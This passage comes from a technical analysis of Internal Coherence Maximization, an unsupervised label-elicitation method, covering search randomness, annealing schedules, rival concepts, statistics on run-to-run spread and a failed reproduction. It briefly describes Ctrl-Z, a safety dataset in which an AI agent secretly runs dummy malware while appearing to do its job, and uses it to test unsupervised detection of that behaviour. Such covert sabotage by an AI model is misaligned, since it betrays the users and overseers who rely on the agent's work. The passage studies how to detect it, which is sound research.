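Two differences may explain why the variant can work anyway. First, it makes the predictions consistent before training on them. Shrivastava and colleagues found that fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions corrected in this way almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, though not for TruthfulQA. Second, the variant relabels a whole part of the dataset at once and keeps the result whether or not the score rises, so it can make large jumps that ordinary ICM never proposes.

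Starting every run from the same zero-shot predictions should make the runs more alike, but it doesn't make them more accurate. If those predictions follow the wrong concept or lean toward one label, every run inherits the same bias. Differences that arise later can also be larger, because the most confident label decides the whole group. If the fine-tuned models in two runs are most confident about different answers to a question, all the labels for that question may differ between the runs.

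Repeated relabeling and training can itself reduce accuracy. When Shrivastava and colleagues enlarged the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, some of their simple methods fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. These methods relabeled a new batch with the updated model between training steps. Training on one fixed set of labels avoided the collapse. Wen and colleagues' variant leaves each part of the data out when training the model that will relabel that part. This may offer some protection, but the variant still trains repeatedly on its own models' labels.

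## Chance during the search: order, acceptance and temperature

Two runs of ICM that start from the same eight labels can finish with different labelings, because the random choice of examples and the random acceptance test both affect the prompt the model uses to predict every later label.

### Order

An example that is clear to the model gets the same label whenever the search reaches it, but an unclear one may get True if it comes up early and False if it comes up late. That label then influences the next unclear example, so the final labeling depends on the path the search took.

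An invented case shows how much the order of labeling can matter. Suppose the initial labels favor concept B over concept A by five to three. A third of the remaining examples are clear, and the model always gives them A's label. It gives the other two thirds the label of whichever concept has more labels in the prompt, or B's in a tie. Each clear example therefore cuts B's lead by one, and each unclear one extends it by one, so A must gain three to overtake. If the dataset is large and the order random, the chance of this is (1/2)³, or one in eight, by the standard formula for random walks, where 1/2 is the ratio of clear to unclear examples. Once A overtakes, every new example gets A's label. In the other seven out of eight runs, the unclear examples keep getting B's label, even though the model and the initial labels are the same and only the order differs. If at least half the examples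 were clear, A would be certain to overtake eventually, and order would affect only the unclear examples labeled before then.

ICM draws examples at random, but gives unlabeled examples with a logical link to labeled ones about 100 times the usual weight. For example, if 256 statements form 128 opposing pairs and the eight initial examples come from different pairs, their eight partners each have a weight of 100 and the other 248 statements each have a weight of 1. The probability that the next draw is a partner is then 800/1,048, or 76%, compared with 3% without the weighting.

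So the first labels the model chooses mostly go to the partners of statements with random labels. ConsistencyFix can then correct a bad initial label early, since it compares the possible combinations for the whole pair. But if it picks the wrong combination, the prompt contains the mistake twice before the search has reached much of the dataset. Later in the run, the weighting makes the program finish most pairs, or most questions with several answers, soon after it starts them.

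### Temperature

Wen and colleagues set the temperature in round n to

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 ln n))

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes simulated annealing as lowering the temperature slowly from a level at which the search is random. ICM's temperature instead falls steeply at first and then hardly at all. It drops from 10 to about 3 by round 10 and to 1.80 by round 100, and is still 1.14 at round 2,560. Reaching the floor of 0.01 would take more than 10⁴³⁸ rounds, so in practice the search never gets there.

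The table gives the chance that the program accepts a drop of 0.1 in the summed log-probability. A new label with a probability of about 0.905 causes this drop if the other labels' probabilities don't change.

| Round | Temperature | Accepted, α = 50 | Accepted, α = 30 | Accepted, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 61% | 74% | 82% |
| 10 | 3.05 | 19% | 37% | 52% |
| 100 | 1.80 | 6% | 19% | 33% |
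| 2,560 | 1.14 | 1.2% | 7% | 17% |

In ordinary annealing, mistakes made at high temperature do little harm because the search later changes every part of the solution many times. ICM revisits its labels far less often. Its high temperatures also occur while the prompt holds only about a dozen labels, so a doubtful label accepted then has more influence than it would if accepted later.

### What a new label must do to be accepted

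When the program adds an example to the labeled set, the sum P(D) gains a term ln p, where p is the probability of the new label. This term is never above zero. The terms for the existing labels also change, because their prompts now contain one more example. Contradictions aside, the program accepts a new label outright only if it makes the other labels more predictable by enough to outweigh its own term.

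When many labels are in place, a very small average gain per existing label is enough to offset the loss from adding a new one. A new label with p = 0.8 lowers the score by 0.223. With 100 existing labels, offsetting that loss takes an average gain of 0.0022 each, as when a probability rises from 0.800 to 0.802. An average fall of the same size would double the loss. Late in the search, acceptance therefore depends largely on the combined effect of many tiny shifts.

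If the other probabilities stay the same, the chance of acceptance simplifies to p^(α/T). At round 100 with α = 50, the exponent is about 28, so a label with probability 0.99 is accepted 76% of the time, one with 0.9 about 5% of the time, and one with 0.7 about once in 20,000 attempts.

Rejection usually only delays a label. The example remains available, and if it is linked to a labeled one, its weight of 100 makes it likely to be selected again soon. Unless the prompt has changed enough to alter the model's preference, the program proposes the same label and draws a new random number. A label with a 6% chance of acceptance per attempt has a 47% chance of being accepted within ten attempts. Much of the randomness in the acceptance test therefore becomes randomness in the order in which labels are added.

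The test works differently when the program returns to an example that already has a label. If the model still gives that label the higher probability, nothing changes. If it now gives the other label the higher probability, switching raises the example's own term in the score, so the test can reject the switch only because of its effect on other labels or on contradictions.

Since confident labels pass the test more easily, ICM may label easy examples before hard ones. Shrivastava and colleagues suspected that this helps, because progressively harder examples might teach the model more than examples in random order. They tried to reproduce the effect with bootstrapping. They kept only the 64 most confident True labels and the 64 most confident False labels from the predictions on 512 examples, and used these in the next round's prompts. Selecting by confidence improved results on TruthfulQA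 after one round but made little difference on GSM8K and Alpaca. With more rounds, it was not much better than choosing predictions at random.

On TruthfulQA, the most confident quarter of zero-shot predictions were significantly more accurate than average, while on GSM8K and Alpaca they were only slightly more accurate. An easy-first order should therefore make the early prompts more reliable on TruthfulQA than on the other two. But bootstrapping has no acceptance test, so this is only indirect evidence about ICM.

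### Why α changes the randomness

Wen and colleagues lower α based only on the speed of the search on the training data, although they found that a larger α usually gives better labels.

A lower α also makes the search more random. The acceptance rule depends on Δ/T, and lowering α shrinks the predictability part of Δ while T stays the same. Lowering α from 50 to 20 has the same effect on acceptance as multiplying both T and the penalty for each contradiction by 2.5. At round 2,560, a run with α = 20 is as likely to accept a given loss of predictability as a run with α = 50 was at about round 13. If one task uses α = 50 and another uses α = 20, part of any difference in their variability may come from α.

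The starting temperature matters for the same reason. Ecosyste.ms lists defaults of α = 100 and a starting temperature of 3 for Sharma's independent implementation, while a sample configuration sets them to 30 and 15. If the program sums log-probabilities as in the published formula, it accepts a loss of 0.1 in the first round about 4% of the time with the defaults and 82% of the time with the sample configuration. Two people using this software could therefore be running very different searches, one nearly greedy and the other very permissive.

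### What the number of rounds implies

Wen and colleagues' test on 128 examples left at most 200 rounds for revisiting examples on TruthfulQA. The table repeats the calculation for Alpaca (2.0 rounds per example) and GSM8K (3.9).

| Task | Rounds for 128 examples | Most rounds left for revisits | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 256 | 136 | 1.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 320 | 200 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 499 | 379 | 3.0 |

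These are upper limits, because every rejected attempt to label a new example also uses a round. Even if all 136 spare rounds on Alpaca were revisits, random draws would leave at least a third of the examples without a revisit.

The Alpaca count is surprisingly low. If the program drew labeled examples as often as unlabeled ones with no link to a labeled example, reaching all 128 examples would take about 2.8 rounds per example, even with the 100-fold weighting, opposing pairs and no rejections. With no weighting, it would take about 5.4. The program that produced the count probably favored unlabeled examples more strongly than the published description suggests, which would leave even less time for correcting old labels.

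Revisits also take a lot of computation. Revisiting each label in a finished set of 256 once takes about 65,000 passes through the model, twice as many as building the set, because every evaluation now covers all 256 labels.

On Alpaca, the program accepted a new example in at least 47% of all rounds. To be accepted that often under the published formula, a new label that did not change the probabilities of the other labels would need a probability of about 0.97 with α = 50, or about 0.94 with α = 20. Such confidence would be odd on a task where models trained on ICM's labels are right 68% of the time. However, new examples might often make the existing labels more predictable, which would allow less probable labels to be accepted.

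The counts would be easier to explain if the program averaged the log-probabilities instead of summing them. A total loss of 0.1 across 100 labels would then be an average loss of 0.001. At round 100 with α = 50, the program would accept that loss 97% of the time, compared with 6% for a sum. A new example would also raise the score whenever its label was more predictable than the average label so far, provided the other labels stayed equally predictable. The acceptance figures above are based on the published formula, which is a sum, and would be far too low for a program that averages.

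### When annealing is guaranteed to succeed

Simulated annealing has a well-known guarantee, which Bruce Hajek made exact in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988). It depends on how deep the traps are. The depth of a local maximum is the smallest drop below its score that a search must accept on the way to a higher one. Let d be the depth of the deepest local maximum that is not a global one. Under Hajek's assumptions, if the temperature falls steadily toward zero, the probability of being at a global maximum approaches 1 exactly when

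Σₙ exp(−d/Tₙ) = ∞

Each term is the probability of accepting a drop of size d in round n. If the sum is finite, the search gets only a limited number of opportunities to leave the deepest trap and may stay there forever.

For a temperature of the form c / ln n, each term equals n^(−d/c), and the sum is infinite exactly when d is no larger than c. Leaving aside the floor, ICM's schedule has c = 10/0.99, or about 10.1. (The extra 1 in its denominator multiplies every term by the same constant, which doesn't affect whether the sum is infinite.)

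The guarantee therefore covers traps up to 10.1 units of U deep. With α = 50, that is a loss of 0.2 in summed log-probability, about the same as one label's probability falling from 0.9 to 0.74. With α = 20, it is a loss of 0.5, about the same as a fall from 0.9 to 0.54. In the toy model, the first step out of the wrong labeling alone lowered U by 171 units. If the program averages the log-probabilities instead of summing them, 10.1 units at α = 50 correspond to a total loss of about 20 across 100 labels, so the guarantee would cover much deeper traps.

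*Asymptotic and Finite-Time Guarantees for Langevin-Based Temperature Annealing in InfoNCE* extends the classical result to a method for training a model's internal representations. Slow logarithmic cooling leads to a global optimum, while faster cooling can leave the search in a worse one. ICM's cooling is also logarithmic, but that does not guarantee a global optimum if the constant is too small.

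ICM also violates the assumptions behind the guarantee. Standard annealing picks a neighboring solution at random, which may be worse than the current one, and then decides whether to accept it. ICM proposes only the most probable label, so even a high temperature cannot move it out of a wrong labeling like the one in the toy model.

The set of labels also grows during the search, whereas Hajek's theorem applies to a fixed set of possible solutions. Under the published formula, U is never above zero and an empty labeled set scores zero, so the empty set has the best possible score among all partial labelings. ICM avoids this useless optimum only because it never removes a label it has accepted.

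The guarantee does not cover a search of a few hundred or a few thousand rounds. Suppose a search over 256 labels is in a trap 10.1 units deep and can leave only by changing one particular label. Even if the program proposed that change every time it drew that label's example, the chance that it would draw the example and accept the loss between rounds 100 and 1,000 is about 0.3%.

### Which contradiction comes first

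ConsistencyFix picks a contradictory pair at random, but this matters only when there are several to choose from. In a dataset of opposing pairs, a new label can contradict only its partner, so there is usually just one contradiction to repair.

Chance can have more effect on questions with many answers. If three different answers to a math problem all have the label True, they form three contradictory pairs. Suppose the program draws the first and second answers and keeps the first as True. It must then compare the first with the third. If it had started with another pair, it would have made different comparisons with different labels in the prompt. If the model ranks the three answers the same way regardless of the other labels, the same answer stays True in any order. The order can change the result if the ranking shifts with the prompt, or if the program reaches its limit on repair attempts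 before it resolves every contradiction.

A repair that removes one contradiction gains only 2 units of U. With α = 50, a loss of 0.04 in summed log-probability cancels this gain. A small change in the model's predictions can therefore determine whether ConsistencyFix makes a repair.

### Prompt order and rounding

The same set of labels can get different scores when the examples are in a different order in the prompt. *Order Matters* compared rearranging the examples in a prompt with replacing them, in models from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and in GPT-5. The two changes caused similar variation in accuracy on new questions. ICM depends on the same kind of prediction in every round, although the experiment did not measure the outcome of a label search.

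ICM's prompts may also lack the good mixing that Qiu and colleagues rely on. If the program adds examples to the prompt in the order it labels them, the 100-fold weighting tends to put the two halves of a pair, or several answers to one question, close together.

Small effects on individual predictions can add up in the score. Suppose a different order shifts each of 100 log-probabilities by a random amount of about 0.01. If the shifts are independent, they change the sum by about 0.1, which is 5 units of U with α = 50. At round 100, that change can raise or lower the chance of accepting a losing move by a factor of 16. If all the shifts went in the same direction, the sum would change by 1, or 50 units. Both changes would be 100 times smaller if the score used the average log-probability instead of the sum.

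Rounding can have similar effects even when the seed and the order are the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% when only the number and type of processors and the number of questions processed together changed, even though the model always chose its most probable next token. Reasoning models write long answers, in which one changed token can affect everything after it. ICM reads only one label at a time, but it puts that label into later prompts, so an early change can spread similarly.

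Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that represents numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If the model's raw scores for True and False lie in this range and the program keeps them in this format, they can tie exactly. A rounding difference of one step can then move the probability of True from 0.50 to 0.53, which may change the label the program chooses.

The same step can also affect the acceptance test, because it changes the log-probability of that one label by 0.06, or 3 units of U with α = 50. At round 100, this alone can make the program about five times more or less likely to accept a losing move. Doing the calculations in 32-bit precision makes such rounding errors much smaller, but it adds computation to a search that already needs a lot.

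## Why some tasks give steadier results than others

Every run of ICM involves randomness at the same steps, but this randomness changes the result more on some tasks than on others. How much it does depends largely on how clearly each example's text indicates a label and on which concepts are salient to the model.

### What the consistency rules prevent

When Wen and colleagues ran the search on Alpaca without its consistency rules, it almost always ended with every example given the same label. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, where the results were only moderately worse than with the rules.

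One likely reason is that the model can judge a single statement from its text more accurately on TruthfulQA than on Alpaca. After training on ICM's labels, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model is right about 91% of the time on TruthfulQA and 68% of the time on Alpaca. Suppose, for illustration, that the model predicts a label by multiplying two sets of odds, one from the statement's text and one from the mix of labels in the prompt. If the text alone gives the correct label a probability of 0.65, the model gets it wrong once more than 65% of the labels in the prompt are the opposite one. If the text gives a probability of 0.9, the model gets it wrong only when more than 90% of those labels are the opposite one.

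When eight labels are set by coin flip, at least six match in 29% of starts, which is enough to override the weaker evidence. Overriding the stronger evidence takes eight identical labels, which occur in only 0.8% of starts. Each resulting wrong label makes the prompt more lopsided, which makes the next error more likely. Alpaca collapsed far more than 29% of the time, but this calculation covers only the start of a run. A prompt can also drift later, and a base model may be biased toward "True" or "False" from the outset.

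A rule that gives paired statements opposite labels prevents this drift, because the prompt then stays close to half True and half False.

Wen and colleagues credit ICM's success mainly to mutual predictability, because removing the rules often increases the variance without lowering the best performance. But the best run is a poor guide for someone who runs ICM only once. Suppose a search without rules reaches 68% accuracy in four runs out of five and collapses to 50% in the fifth. The average is 64.4% and the standard deviation is 7.2 points, yet about half of all sets of three runs would include no collapse.

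### Stability that comes from the golden labels

Results on TruthfulQA may also look steadier than they should, because its consistency rule draws on the golden labels, so one obvious answer can determine the others. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues raise this label leak as a problem for accuracy, but it can also make separate runs agree.

Suppose a question has five answers and the model labels each one correctly with a probability of 0.7, independently across answers and runs. Without a rule, two runs give the same label to 58% of the answers on average. The leaky rule leaves only two possible labelings of the question, the correct one and its flip. If the search picks whichever matches at least three of the model's five original labels, it is right 84% of the time, and two runs agree on 73% of the answers on average. The model's own accuracy is still 0.7 per answer, so the additional agreement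 comes from the golden labels. When two runs disagree on a question, they now disagree on all five answers.

Two results suggest that the leak explains only part of ICM's accuracy on this task. Running the search without rules also removes the leak, but made the results only moderately worse. In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments, zero-shot predictions corrected with the leaky rule were still worse training data than golden labels.

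Neither result shows how much the leak narrows the spread between runs. Measuring this would require comparing the leaky rule with one that doesn't need golden labels, such as "two different answers cannot both be True". Wen and colleagues compared their rule only with having no rule.

### Scattered runs and runs that agree on the wrong concept

Consistency rules can keep a run from collapsing, but they don't determine which concept the labels should follow. In Wen and colleagues' test, the correct labels followed a hidden preference for poems about the sun. The task description mentioned only choosing the better poem, so Llama 70B had no information about this preference, and ICM's accuracy stayed at chance.

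Accuracy may have been at chance here because no concept stood out and the runs scattered, in which case two labelings would agree on about half the examples. It may also have been at chance because every run followed the model's own idea of a good poem. The labelings would then agree almost completely and still be right only half the time. Wen and colleagues explain the result by saying that the model's concept of poem quality has nothing to do with the sun, which fits the second explanation. However, they report accuracy, and distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing the labelings with one another.

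The table shows what to expect from repeated runs on a balanced dataset, assuming any rival concept is unrelated to the intended one.

| Concepts that the model finds salient | Agreement between runs | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 50% | Near chance in every run |
| A rival only | High | Near chance in every run |
| The intended concept and a rival, about equally | High within two groups of runs, about 50% between them | High in one group, near chance in the other |
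| The intended concept only | High | High in every run |

A user without golden labels can observe only the middle column, where the second and fourth rows look the same.

### How strongly a rival concept can pull

Canavan and colleagues provide the best evidence on rival concepts. They tested bootstrapping and several kinds of probe instead of ICM, because Shrivastava and colleagues had found that bootstrapping produces similarly accurate labels with much less compute. Their results therefore only suggest what ICM would do.

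Canavan and colleagues altered GSM8K so that a professor agreed with a randomly chosen one of the two solutions. The professor's opinion lowered accuracy much more than changes in punctuation or tense did, and they suggest that this is because it is the most salient of the three features.

ICM's consistency rule would not stop a labeler from always siding with the professor. Such a labeler would mark "Response 1 is more correct" True and the reversed claim False, or the other way round, and both labelings satisfy the rule.

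On LIAR, even though the prompt explicitly names the concept, every method except ensembles of one type of probe followed political stance, the more salient concept, when the prompt asked about facts.

Bootstrapping followed the wrong concept on LIAR but not on Civil Comments, a dataset of news-site comments. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that the method will do well on another.

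ICM runs on LIAR would probably agree closely and label statements by political stance. When a competing pattern like this is strong enough to override an explicit instruction, eight random labels seem unlikely to determine the outcome.

### Lopsided datasets

Most of the evidence for ICM comes from datasets without these problems. Shrivastava and colleagues describe the training sets as roughly balanced, with objective answers and no widespread feature more salient than the truth. Real data may be much less balanced. A dataset for detecting malicious computer commands, for example, may have thousands of harmless examples and very few harmful ones.

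Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100% and trained CCS probes and probes based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the model's internal activations vary most. Both kinds of probe did much worse when every training solution was correct than when the set was balanced. When every solution was incorrect, they did about as well as with the balanced set, or better. The second result is surprising because the preprocessing subtracts the average activation for each answer word, which should remove most of the information about truth when all the claims have the same truth value.

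A second dataset, Ctrl-Z, is closer to a real security task. Each example is a sequence of ten commands from an AI agent that either does its assigned job or downloads and runs dummy malware while pretending to do it. The training sets contained 50%, 99% or 100% safe sequences. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing would score 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method that used this training set scored above 0.75. A probe trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

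Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the same experiments, that performance was already low on the balanced set because of salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so labels that follow length don't distinguish between them.

ICM's random start would cause another problem on such data. If 99% of the sequences are safe, a random set of eight examples will contain no malicious ones 92% of the time. Coin flips would still label about four of them malicious. The first prompts would then make malicious sequences look common without including a real one.

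If the search recovered from this start, it could easily overcorrect and label everything safe. That labeling would be highly predictable and 99% accurate, and every run could reach it, but it would miss every attack. On a lopsided dataset, then, high accuracy and close agreement between runs can both be signs of collapse.

### Questions without a right answer

A method can also settle on an answer where none exists. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted extreme scores for the math and middling scores for the opinions. To check this, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from within the math examples. A share of 50% means that the two kinds of example received the same distribution of scores, and higher shares are better.

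None of the unsupervised methods reached 60%, though some separated right from wrong math solutions well. Some methods learned to tell math from politics instead of truth from falsehood. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping converged on classifying all politically liberal answers as correct. If ICM behaved similarly, its runs might agree closely on these questions too, but the agreement would reflect a political leaning in the model's predictions.

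### Does pretraining rule out coherent but false labelings?

These results are relevant to Qiu and colleagues' argument that pretraining makes most self-consistent falsehoods less coherent than the truth. They expect this effect to grow as models get better at reasoning, because a stronger model can detect contradictions that aren't obvious from its training data.

In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to small groups of related applied-math problems, along with solutions it was instructed to make "incorrect but convincing". A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then scored them. When it scored solutions one at a time, it assigned higher probability to the deceptive ones. When it measured how much the solutions in a group made one another more probable, the honest ones scored higher. A weak model could therefore use coherence to detect errors that it missed in single solutions.

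This is evidence for their argument, but the test may be easier than the one ICM faces. The instruction asked for convincing errors but didn't require them all to follow one rule. A labeling that always sides with the professor makes systematic errors, so they are easy to predict from one another.

According to Qiu and colleagues, the protection requires the true labeling to be more coherent than the average labeling drawn from the model's own probability distribution, though it doesn't have to contain the most likely answer to every question. If this condition fails, their result guarantees nothing, and the search may converge on a labeling that is coherent but false.

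The toy model with concepts A and B illustrates the condition. The logarithm of the joint probability averages −1.67 over labelings drawn from the model. The all-A labeling has −0.58, above that average, so the condition holds if A is the truth. The all-B labeling has −1.77, just below it, so the condition narrowly fails if B is the truth. The condition concerns only how probable the true labeling is, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that a search will find that labeling. Even when A is the truth, half the runs that always choose the most probable label end at B.

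The condition also doesn't guarantee that the true labeling is the most coherent one. Suppose the model gives a labeling by political stance a probability of 50%, gives a labeling by factual correctness 20%, and splits the remaining 30% equally among a thousand others. The average log probability is −3.10, and the true labeling's is −1.61, so the true labeling easily meets the condition. But the political labeling is two and a half times as probable, so a perfect search would choose it every time.

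Qiu and colleagues' argument works best against labelings that contradict known facts, such as those matching a conspiracy theory, and is much weaker against labelings that follow the wrong concept. On LIAR, for example, labels that follow political stance need not conflict with anything the model learned in pretraining, because they can be good answers to a different question. The same is true of labels that judge poems by their quality when the hidden rule concerns the sun. Pretraining may even favor the mistake when a professor endorses a wrong answer, since professors are usually right about math.

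The experiments still don't refute it, because Canavan and colleagues didn't search for the most coherent labeling and their Llama models are far weaker than today's best. A full search with a stronger model might give more weight to the instruction in the prompt. But their results show that a pretrained model's knowledge is not enough to keep every unsupervised method on the intended concept.

Qiu and colleagues also warn that unlabeled examples concentrated on a narrow subject can outnumber the relevant examples from pretraining, and that the loss of accuracy can then be arbitrarily large. They suggest using fewer examples or stopping early. By this reasoning, obscure subjects should be riskier for ICM than common misconceptions or school math.

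### Larger models

On TruthfulQA, ICM nearly matched golden labels with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model (90.9% test accuracy compared with 92.0%), but not with the 8-billion-parameter model. This fits the idea that a larger model gets clearer evidence from each statement and so depends less on the labels that happen to be in the prompt.

Wen and colleagues found a similar trend when they trained reward models, which score replies to users. With labels for 5,000 pairs of replies, average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 69% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 79% with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, and with 512 pairs it rose from 63% to 74%. However, the Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human-labeled pairs was more accurate on average than its unsupervised counterpart. The difference was clearest on two hard test sets, where the model trained on human labels reached 66% and most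 of the other reward models were near chance.

Higher accuracy limits how much runs can differ, but a more capable model isn't necessarily steadier. If a rival concept is also more salient in that model, its runs may agree more closely on the wrong labels. The type of training may matter too. In a small comparison by Qiu and colleagues, coherence scores from larger base models agreed better with human rankings of chatbots than those from smaller ones. The trend with size was less favorable for reasoning models and least favorable for chat models.

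### Moral judgments

Alizadeh and colleagues tested ICM with four base models on several kinds of moral question. On 2,024 judgments from Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's label accuracy was at least 81% with every model.

Results varied much more on ETHICS, a benchmark that separates moral judgments by ethical framework. Alizadeh and colleagues used 1,024 examples for each of four frameworks. Common-sense morality was the easiest. ICM raised accuracy from a zero-shot 65% to 86% for Llama 8B, and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. On questions of duty and justice, ICM raised Llama 8B from about 58% to 80%, while Llama 70B reached about 94%. Utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, were the hardest. ICM reached only 60% with Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, and 82% with Llama 70B.

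The utilitarian questions compare two statements, so they allow the same asymmetry rule as Alpaca. A suitable rule evidently doesn't make a task easy if the model gives both statements a similar chance of being better.

Model size explains only some of the differences. Llama 70B beat Llama 8B by about 12 percentage points on average across the ETHICS frameworks, but OLMo2, with 13 billion parameters, performed about as well as Llama 70B.

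Alizadeh and colleagues mention no repeated runs or seeds, so their results can't show how much accuracy would vary between runs on the same task. On common-sense morality, Mistral 7B and Llama 8B started two points apart and finished ten points apart. The wider gap could reflect a real difference between the models, or one of the searches may have gone unusually well or badly.

The accuracies limit how much two runs can disagree. If both runs label 96% of the examples correctly, they can differ on at most 8% of the labels. If both are 60% accurate, they could differ on as many as 80%. Runs on common-sense morality with Mistral that match the reported accuracy can therefore differ on only a few labels, while runs on utilitarian questions could differ on many without any change in average accuracy.

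Alizadeh and colleagues also tested social bias with 8,094 statements that combine a human right with a group of people, such as "women have the right to equal pay". Failing to affirm the right counted as an error. The base models' average error rate was about 12% without ICM and 4.1% with it. The researchers interpret the improvement as evidence that ICM brings out and stabilizes moral knowledge the models already have.

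Another possible explanation is that the search drifted toward labeling statements True. Because True always counts as the correct answer on this test, a search that labeled everything True would make no errors, and even a partial drift would lower the error rate, whether or not the model had become better at moral judgment. Adding false statements about rights to the dataset would help separate the two explanations, because a search that drifted toward True would get those wrong.

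## Measured spread and attempts at reproduction

Alizadeh and colleagues give one accuracy for each model and type of moral question, and most other publications on ICM also give single accuracies. The main exception is the original paper, which gives a margin for each accuracy. Other groups have since used or rebuilt the algorithm, and one of them could not reproduce the original results. The only experiment with many seeds tested a related method.

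### The margins in the original paper

Wen and colleagues compare test accuracy across three sources of labels: ICM, the golden labels (or, for Alpaca, the labels of individual human annotators), and the majority vote of ten labels per example from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model.

| Task | ICM | Golden (Alpaca: human) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 78.1 ± 0.5 | 75.1 ± 0.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 92.0 ± 1.0 | 81.9 ± 1.6 |
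| Alpaca | 68.0 ± 0.7 | 65.5 ± 0.6 | 65.2 ± 0.5 |
| Author gender | 79.7 ± 0.4 | 80.5 ± 0.3 | 77.0 ± 0.0 |

The paper never defines "±". The caption for the first three tasks mentions the average and variance "across three runs", but it is unclear whether each run included a new search or only new training on the same labels.

The margins more likely describe the spread between runs than the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions. For Alpaca, with 933 test examples and 68% accuracy, that uncertainty would be about 1.5 points, twice the reported margin. The margins could be standard deviations, standard errors or variances. For GSM8K, a margin of 0.8 would imply a standard deviation of 0.8, 1.4 or 0.9 points respectively, so the choice matters only moderately. The units are also inconsistent. The same appendix gives the accuracy of the probing method CCS on TruthfulQA as 63.0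 ± 0.001. With 1,000 test examples, a single changed answer moves accuracy by 0.1 points, so this margin must be a fraction, although the accuracy is a percentage.

The golden labels need no search, so their margins can only come from later steps such as fine-tuning. If all the margins are standard deviations, their root mean square is 0.64 points for ICM and 0.65 for the golden and human labels. The ICM runs may all have used one labeling, in which case the margins contain no information about the search. Or each run may have repeated the search, with little effect on test accuracy.

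### What three runs can establish

Three results can lie close together by luck, even if the search varies widely from run to run. If results follow a normal distribution with true standard deviation σ, and n runs have an observed standard deviation s, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, this quantity falls below 0.051 in 2.5% of cases. Setting 2s²/σ² equal to 0.051 gives σ = 6.3s, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for σ. The lower end is about 0.5s.

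If ICM's margins are standard deviations over three complete runs, the true standard deviations could therefore be as high as 5.0 points on GSM8K, 4.4 on Alpaca, 3.8 on TruthfulQA and 2.5 on author gender. Pooling the four tasks would lower the upper limit to 1.2 points, but this assumes that they all have the same true spread, which is doubtful because removing the consistency rules affects them so differently.

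A normal distribution is also a poor description of a search that usually works and occasionally collapses. If each run collapses with probability p, three runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)³. This is still 5% when p is 63%, so three successful runs cannot rule out a collapse rate that high. More runs narrow both limits:

| Runs | Highest plausible standard deviation | Highest plausible collapse rate if no run collapsed |
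|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 times the observed one | 63% |
| 10 | 1.8 times | 26% |
| 30 | 1.3 times | 10% |
| 100 | 1.2 times | 3% |

A researcher would need 59 runs without a collapse to show with the same confidence that fewer than 5% of runs collapse. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* used ICM to predict the opinions of different groups of people, and one search took four to six hours. At that rate, 59 searches in a row would take 10 to 15 days for one task and one model.

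The uncertainty also affects the claim that ICM matches golden labels. ICM trails them by 1.1 points on GSM8K and TruthfulQA and by 0.8 on author gender. If the margins are standard deviations over three complete runs, none of these gaps is statistically significant under a standard t-test, though ICM scores lower on all three datasets. ICM's 2.5-point lead over human labels on Alpaca would be clearly significant. But if all three runs used the same labeling, the test would establish the lead only for that labeling, and a new search might not reproduce it.

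### A reproduction that failed

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce the original paper's results on Alpaca and author gender with the official code. One member of their team, Fabien Roger, also coauthored the original paper. The team confirmed with Wen and colleagues that they were using the same hyperparameters.

On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search finished labeling its batch of 256 examples. On author gender, accuracy reached about 65% and gradually fell to about 60%. Other researchers told the team they had similar problems, but the post doesn't say how many researchers or which tasks. It also gives no collapse rate.

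An accuracy of 46% on about 250 labels is within the range that random guessing would produce. The fall from 75% is harder to explain. Suppose that the run had 250 labels when it reached 46% and that it never changed a label after the peak. The share of later labels that were correct then depends on when the peak came:

| Labels in place at the 75% peak | Later labels that were correct |
|---|---|
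| 20 | 43% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 150 | 3% |

An early peak could be mostly luck. A labeler that is right 60% of the time gets at least 15 of its first 20 labels right about one time in eight. If the peak came later, the search must have chosen mostly wrong labels afterward or overwritten many correct ones. Random new labels would only have pulled accuracy toward 50%. Giving every new example the same label would have had the same effect, since each pair contains one true and one false statement. Mostly wrong labels would suggest a polarity flip partway through the run. Finding out which of these happened would require the labels as well as the accuracy curve.

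The decline on author gender could be of a milder kind. If the peak came at 100 labels and the run finished at 256, the later labels were about 57% correct, so they could have diluted more accurate early ones. The run still ended 15 points below the model's zero-shot accuracy of about 75%.

### Possible explanations

The stray space at the end of the prompt, which leads Llama to predict a number, may have lowered accuracy in both the original experiments and the reproduction. But since both used the same prompt format, the space can't by itself explain why one group succeeded and the other failed.

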